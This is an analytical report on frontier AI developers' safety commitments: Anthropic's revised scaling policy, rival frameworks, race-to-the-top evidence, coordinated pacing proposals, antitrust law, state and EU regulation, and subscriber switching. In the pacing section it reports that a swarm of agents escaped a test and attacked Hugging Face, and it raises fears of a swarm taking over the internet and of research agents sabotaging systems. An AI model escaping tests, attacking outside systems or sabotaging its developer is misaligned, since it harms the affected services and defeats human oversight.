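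It is hard to conclude from this that Anthropic has promised a delay. The prospectus does not identify the future models or give dates for them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable one. Even if it will, a promised delay would also require Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

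However, Amodei disclosed in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The decision came before the announcement about the threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches believes that the schedule did change, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but objects that outsiders never saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The delay is fair evidence that the company will sometimes slow down without a promise that requires it, though outsiders cannot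 tell how much it slowed.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI put its clause into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It applies if another developer creates or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
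- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

Google DeepMind takes a broader approach in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, presenting some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. Its own adoption of the framework's procedures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google can invoke this clause without any particular rival doing something dangerous first, and the clause does not require it to announce a change or stay ahead of the least careful company.

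All three companies assume that a safeguard is worth less when rivals don't have it. This assumption is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. If thieves can take an equally capable model from a poorly defended competitor, guarding one company's weights protects the public much less. But if a company's own research agents might sabotage its systems, better monitoring reduces that danger whatever its rivals do.

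### If a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards

Suppose a competitor releases a model as good as any from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and doesn't filter questions about weapons. Suppose also that models this good can help a science graduate make a known biological weapon.

Anthropic's plan for this danger is to keep its existing protections regardless of what rivals do. These include programs that screen for dangerous content and rewards for people who find ways around them. To weaken these protections, the company would have to depart from the plan or rewrite it.

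OpenAI could weaken its safeguards once it had confirmed that a rival had released an unguarded model. Its condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because people could already misuse the rival's model, and a second unguarded model might add little risk. The condition is therefore easiest to satisfy when the rival has been most reckless. OpenAI would still have to remain more protective than the rival, but that minimum falls as the rival's standards fall. Google could cite its competitor's conduct as a reason not to apply its own procedures, and its clause sets no minimum.

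The comparison changes if the models can also automate AI research. Anthropic's plan is much weaker at that level, and the presence of a careless rival means that neither of its promises to delay applies. It could keep training. If it considered the industry's overall risk high, and justified continuing partly by arguing that its own models added little, it would have to publish:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'
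- how the comparison affected its decision
- what good would come of continuing
- what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If that argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval is normally enough. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to stop in these circumstances. It now promises instead to explain its decision and get the two extra approvals.

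OpenAI's clause works the same way for AI that improves itself as for weapons, because the company's framework covers both. Google's framework also covers both. None of the three companies is required to relax its commitments, and a company that worries about its reputation or lawsuits may well decide not to.

### The argument over dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy in TIME, saying he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. It says the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

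Whether that is true depends on what a company would lose by pausing. In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows down alone, it still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. The model does not include safety research that only a leading company can do, or any influence that comes from being in front. Anthropic's argument holds only if those benefits outweigh what slowing down alone would achieve. Since the company profits from believing that they do, outsiders have reason to want evidence.

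Another defence is that Anthropic never promised quite what people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast".

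Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post argued about what an earlier piece on if-then commitments meant by delaying AI development "if needed". One granted that the phrase did not explicitly mean a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange if it carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying". Others had long doubted that the company was bound. Before the rewrite, a comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

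The critics read the 2023 text more accurately than Karnofsky does, because in it Anthropic specifically refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. His reading fits the 2024 text better, given its footnote. Anthropic had the right to make all of these changes, but each one that concerned competitors weakened the promise.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that although Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy, doing so ended an experiment in whether a company would restrict itself. In his view, people now have to decide how far they trust Anthropic to choose wisely. He also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. But he did not conclude that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety, since a company can take precautions that it never promised.

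This objection also applies to Appendix A. A conditional promise is supposed to encourage rivals to invest in safety because they expect Anthropic to match them. Rivals can rely on the promise only if it will still be in force when it becomes hard to keep. But the board can change the policy, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

The research organisation GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the revision, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that rivals will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

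The dispute resumed in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its stated mission. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded by listing decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced several of the decisions. Amodei's list supports the claim that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it can't replace the promise, which let outsiders know in advance when the company would do so.

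### Rivals, politics or unworkable thresholds

Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced version 3.0, and only some of them concern competitors.

One problem was that Anthropic's thresholds were hard to apply. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company took the precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

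Politics was another factor. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would recognize the danger and coordinate the response. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and efforts to promote safety made little progress with the federal government.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. It had met the level 3 requirements at reasonable cost. The higher levels were largely undefined, but might require protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security of that standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

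Unclear thresholds explain why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of controls with a demand for strong arguments, but not why it dropped the promise to wait for those arguments. It could have kept a vaguer rule and still stopped whenever it couldn't argue its case strongly enough. Thresholds also remain vague, as the dispute over a factor of 1.97 shows.

Impossible requirements better explain why Anthropic abandoned the pause, but only in combination with competition. A company with no rivals could wait for the security to be invented, although this would delay its revenue. Anthropic might have to wait for years while others overtook it. Competition also made politics a reason to abandon the pause, since a law that bound every developer would have removed the disadvantage of stopping.

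However, Anthropic was responding to competition it expected. The company writes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". No rival had undercut it in the way its old footnote described. Anthropic revised the promise before keeping it could become much of a disadvantage, so the revision can't show what the company would have done under real pressure.

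Anthropic did not mention customers among its reasons for the decision, and customers did not visibly punish the company for it. Claude gained a surge of new users within days, but this was because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

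## How safety practices spread between rivals, and what makes them bind

Competition can also spread good practice through a race to the top, in which developers copy or outdo each other's precautions because this brings them staff, customers or a better reputation. Anthropic has long cited this as part of its reason for existing, and its chief executive makes the case most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

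### How one company's practice could become everyone's

A safety practice starts to spread when one developer adopts it and stays in business. Until then, a company can say that the precaution is too expensive or technically impossible, and outsiders can't easily dispute it. Once a rival sells a competitive product with the precaution in place, the company can no longer credibly say this. If the rival also publishes its method, copying it takes much less work than inventing it did. Business customers can then ask for the precaution in their contracts, and legislators can require it knowing that it is feasible.

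Amodei puts most weight on recruitment as a way for safety practices to spread between rivals. He writes that many people chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have the same effect.

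Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company has good reason to care what they think of it. Precautions slow a company down, but those that attract better researchers help it regain some of that speed, so it can take more of them without falling behind. This can happen without an agreement between rivals or a new law.

The evidence for the recruitment effect is thin, since Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Rivals may therefore get a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that by leading, it speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are badly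 inadequate.

### Practices that spread, and one that didn't

Four practices have left a clear enough trail of dates to test the idea.

| Practice | Early adopters | Some later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a system card, a report on a new model's risks and tests | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023; xAI, August 2025 |
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, February 2025 |
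| Letting a US government institute test models before release | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
| Adding stronger safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |

Safety frameworks fit the theory best, at least at first. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit. Neither had yet promised governments that it would. Most other developers waited until February 2025, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. The early frameworks gave governments an example of what to ask for, but most other developers needed a public commitment with a deadline before they published their own.

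Some of the pressure to publish system cards came from rivals' staff. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, and it published one the next month. Even companies that usually publish cards don't always do so on time. In spring 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could start using the model.

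OpenAI and Anthropic introduced biological safeguards within a short time of each other, but imitation is only one possible explanation. OpenAI's framework already called for stronger safeguards at a certain level of capability, and its models were improving at about the same time as Anthropic's. Both companies may have reached the level at which their own rules required stronger safeguards.

Government seems to have mattered more than rivals in the spread of pre-release testing. When the three newer participants signed up on 5 May 2026, the White House was considering executive orders on AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). That summer it drew up a voluntary framework for vetting models before release, but refused to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.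 Because recruits and customers can't read the framework, they can't hold a company to it.

Rivals have copied some safety practices, but they have retreated from promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for a July 2026 safety ranking found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A large company can publish a document or add a content filter with little sacrifice, while a pause could make it lose its position. Companies can also copy a rival's retreat, as GovAI worried they would when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

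### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 White House commitments. The researchers used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

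The study could count only public evidence, so a zero may mean that a company has poor security or that it doesn't disclose its security practices, sometimes for good reasons. Either way, a promise does little to reassure outsiders if they can't check it.

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company had to publish a document by a set date. Twenty companies had signed by February 2025. At the end of that year, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. The other eight had missed the deadline by most of a year, unless they had published something METR did not count.

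The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades a wider range of conduct. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table compares the scores in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous summer.

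| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade in 2026 | Change in grade since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | None |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | Up from D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | None |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | Down from D |
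| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | Down from D |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | New |

Since winter, one company's grade has risen and four have fallen, but over the full year, six of the seven companies in both summer editions gained a little, while xAI lost almost half its score. The average for the seven rose from 1.40 to 1.47, too small a change to mean much given that the mix of indicators also changed.

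Scores differ much more between companies than they have changed over time. Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral. In a strong race to the top, low-scoring companies should move closer to the leaders, but xAI fell further behind and the leader's score barely changed. On "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that people might lose control of, no company scored above a D+ and six got an F.

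NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* shows that the four companies at the bottom of the table are the four that didn't answer the survey. This may have lowered their scores, because the graders had less information about them. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, which is to release models that anyone can download and modify. A low grade has therefore not been enough to make these companies explain themselves to the graders, let alone change a rule. Meta did improve, but there is no sign that the index caused this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves, since they combine technical assessments with governance and transparency.

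### Pacing the Frontier

Slowing down is hard to spread by example, because the first company to do it loses ground. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers do it together. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause theirs too. They would all resume only after they had studied the problem and met certain safety thresholds. Versions of the scheme range from one enforced only by public pressure to one required by law.

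The idea came back in 2026 as AI began to do more of the work of building AI. In June, Anthropic called on frontier developers to create a verifiable way to slow down or pause together, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, so that it could be slowed if necessary. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

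In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) released in September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. His first reason for it was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

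He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to scheme or to act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside body, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
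2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Under the plan, companies would continue training models but would have to take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would have to confirm that they had. Anthropic committed only to the first step and did not promise to slow down unilaterally.

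Rivals responded within hours to Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would take in embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not address Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with the call. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, saw it as an attempt by the leading companies to write the rules for everyone.

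On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

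In 17 days, outside evaluation had gone from one company's promise to an accord with six signatures, which is the best recent evidence for a race to the top. The signatures are weaker evidence of how much evaluators can see. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but wrote that neither was giving them the full access an employee has, partly because both companies have intellectual property to protect. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, the part of Amodei's plan that companies would lose the most by adopting.

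In November, Anthropic took a small step towards such a limit on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company thinks it can exercise if its rivals don't do the same. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

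### What rivals may lawfully agree

The second step of Amodei's plan raises an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal regardless of their effect, including "naked" agreements between competitors, whose only purpose is to restrict output. If a court put a slowdown pact in that class, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

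The law firm contrasts two ways of writing a pact. In one, companies agree to slow the development of capabilities together. In the other, they invest jointly in safety research and each decides its own timetable. A court would look at the second much more kindly, but it wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line:

| Usually lawful | Closer to an agreement to restrict output |
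|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats, misuse and flaws in models | Discussing when to release models |
| Reporting incidents to each other | Discussing how much to invest in training |
| Sharing defensive techniques and testing models jointly | Discussing capabilities or the conditions for deployment |
| Slowing down by independent decision | Slowing down by agreement |

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price-cutting would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that an industry could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was unreasonable.

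Customers are now using the same argument against AI developers. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers in the United States. They say that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day of Amodei's essay, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They also cite the July employee statement and its admission of competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and executives who publicly endorse the same idea on the same day have not necessarily made one. Each company remains free to slow down by itself, but the suit shows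 that customers can press a company to go faster as well as to take more care.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in the same week that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk.

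Critics outside government were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, warned that companies that help set a shared safety threshold also influence when competitors can release their models. A threshold set in good faith and well designed for safety can still have that effect.

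Much of the disagreement over antitrust law disappears when discussions about safety are treated separately from agreements on the speed of development. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about threat reports and joint tests, but his argument doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on a maximum rate of progress, which race models suggest would reduce the danger most.

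Companies have little official guidance on how far they can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to Winston &amp; Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). In September, the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. As late as 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI &amp; Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation. Guidance would be only a partial help, because it describes what the agencies will prosecute and doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

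Competition law also makes a pact harder to police. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can restrain each other only if each soon finds out when the other has moved ahead. But capabilities, training plans and release dates are the subjects that are legally riskiest for competitors to discuss. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this by checking each company's conduct without passing its plans to a rival. A statute would go further. If a legislature ordered every developer to wait 60 days, each could comply without agreeing on anything with a competitor.

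### What the law makes of a company's own promises

California, New York and the European Union now legally require the safety frameworks that developers first adopted voluntarily, but no law yet sets such a waiting period.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
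| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Write it, publish it and follow it | Write it, publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the European Commission |
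| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks and how it protects its model weights. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows SB 53 closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

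Under these laws, a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it risks a penalty, which was not true of the promises of 2023 and 2024. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Before the law, this would have been a dispute about reputation, but now a vague sentence in a framework can determine whether a company has broken the law. That gives companies a reason to write clearly or to promise less.

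Developers may respond to California's SB 53 by promising less. The law lets a developer weaken its safety framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't require companies to promise a pause. If it had been in force in 2023, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause commitment by publishing the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is only $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with just enough revenue to fall under the law, and far less for the largest developers.

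A company can also choose which of its promises the law covers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The law requires a company to follow the document it offers as its framework. Promises made only in the other document may still matter if the company lies about them, but the law doesn't bind the company to them in the same way.

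The European rules go further. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and developers can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable under criteria set in advance. It can revise its safety framework, but it must record how and why, and send the new version to the Commission within five working days. The Act's duties apply whatever the framework says, so the Commission could object to a revision that left serious risks uncontrolled. It could also fine a company with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million.

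Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act but has to show that it complies in some other way. Signatories don't have to publish their full frameworks, so the public may see less than the regulator does. This may partly explain why Mistral signed the code but got an F for its safety framework from the Future of Life Institute.

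The American laws are less secure than the European one, because Congress could override them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's November proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Whether Congress should instead stop states from making their own rules was still disputed at the end of November.

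## How readily users switch between AI services, and what they switch for

The law does little to enforce safety promises, so whether developers keep them depends a lot on whether customers would leave one that didn't. A threat to leave is credible only if switching is easy and a rival's service is about as good. Judging by how people spend, both conditions hold fairly well for AI. There is much less evidence that anyone leaves over safety.

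### Consumers who pay

In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied credit and debit card payments by 174 million people in the United States from January 2021 to April 2026, and picked out those made to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. To be reasonably sure of seeing each person's main card, they counted only months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

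In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid at least one of the four companies; 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic. Nearly all who paid had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning under $50,000. Two banks found similar numbers among their own customers. The Bank of America Institute put the share of paying households at about 3 percent in February (KBIA, *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?*, 2026), and PNC put it at about 2 percent (Illingworth, *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, 2026).

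Annual subscriber retention ranged from 20 to 45 percent across the four companies, lower than for many other subscription products. If people left at a steady pace, 6 to 13 percent of subscribers would leave every month. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) compares this retention with 91 percent for business software, but that figure measures revenue from companies, so the two aren't directly comparable.

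Turnover this high makes a boycott hard to detect. KBIA reported that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in mid-2026. If subscribers left at the same rate as the Americans in the study, roughly three to six million would leave in an ordinary month.

Switching rose around major model releases, which suggests that many people who switch want a better model. Paying for two services at once is common but has become less so as each company's models have gained capabilities.

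Egan and colleagues also built a mathematical model of demand. Someone might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because each service makes the other more useful. These explanations have different implications for competition, and the researchers separated them by following the same people over time. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI, but much less in which provider they prefer. Consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a person who already has one gains less from a second.

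AI companies have little room to raise prices. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price rise, or $2 on a $20 plan, cuts demand by 46 percent, as UA.News reported in *Робоча стаття Гарварду*. In their analysis, a company could escape this pressure only with a lead in quality that rivals can't match, and so far rivals have kept catching up.

The study leaves out free users and enterprise accounts. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90 percent of people who use ChatGPT on their phones never pay. Still, consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, compared with about 20 percent of Anthropic's, so mass cancellations would hurt OpenAI much more.

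Card records also don't show why people switch. They run through March and April 2026, just after OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and payments to Anthropic grew in the months before the data end. But Egan and colleagues also report rapid growth in those payments after a model release, according to Market Business News. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) lists other possible causes, including new features for paying users and Super Bowl adverts that mocked ChatGPT's advertising. The payments alone can't show how much of the growth came from the boycott.

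### One assistant or several

People who already use a second AI assistant can quickly leave the first. Estimates of how many people use more than one range from under a fifth to over four-fifths, mostly because researchers have counted different things. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from technology forums and professional networks. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and weighted the answers to match the AI-using public. The newsletter Big Technology published figures from Apptopia, which tracks app use.

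| Source | What counts as using several | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | Used two or more in the past six months | 82% |
| Zou, June 2026 | Has a different main assistant for different tasks | 43% |
| Apptopia, autumn 2026 | Actively uses two or more | Under 20% |

The lower figures better reflect the general public. Four in five people in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant, so most users know an alternative exists even if they rarely use it.

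Cohen and colleagues looked for switching in worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, comparing the 30 days before and after each of fifteen major launches. The number of daily users across all the assistants grew by about 13.7 percent on average after a launch. If users were only moving from one app to another, that total would have stayed about the same. The researchers found little sign that companies gained users at each other's expense. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, ChatGPT grew too.

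The launches may not have caused the growth. The whole market was expanding anyway, and some launches came so close together that the researchers counted the same growth more than once. The result is also compatible with the card data, because Egan and colleagues studied only paying users, and most people with an AI app on their phone pay nothing.

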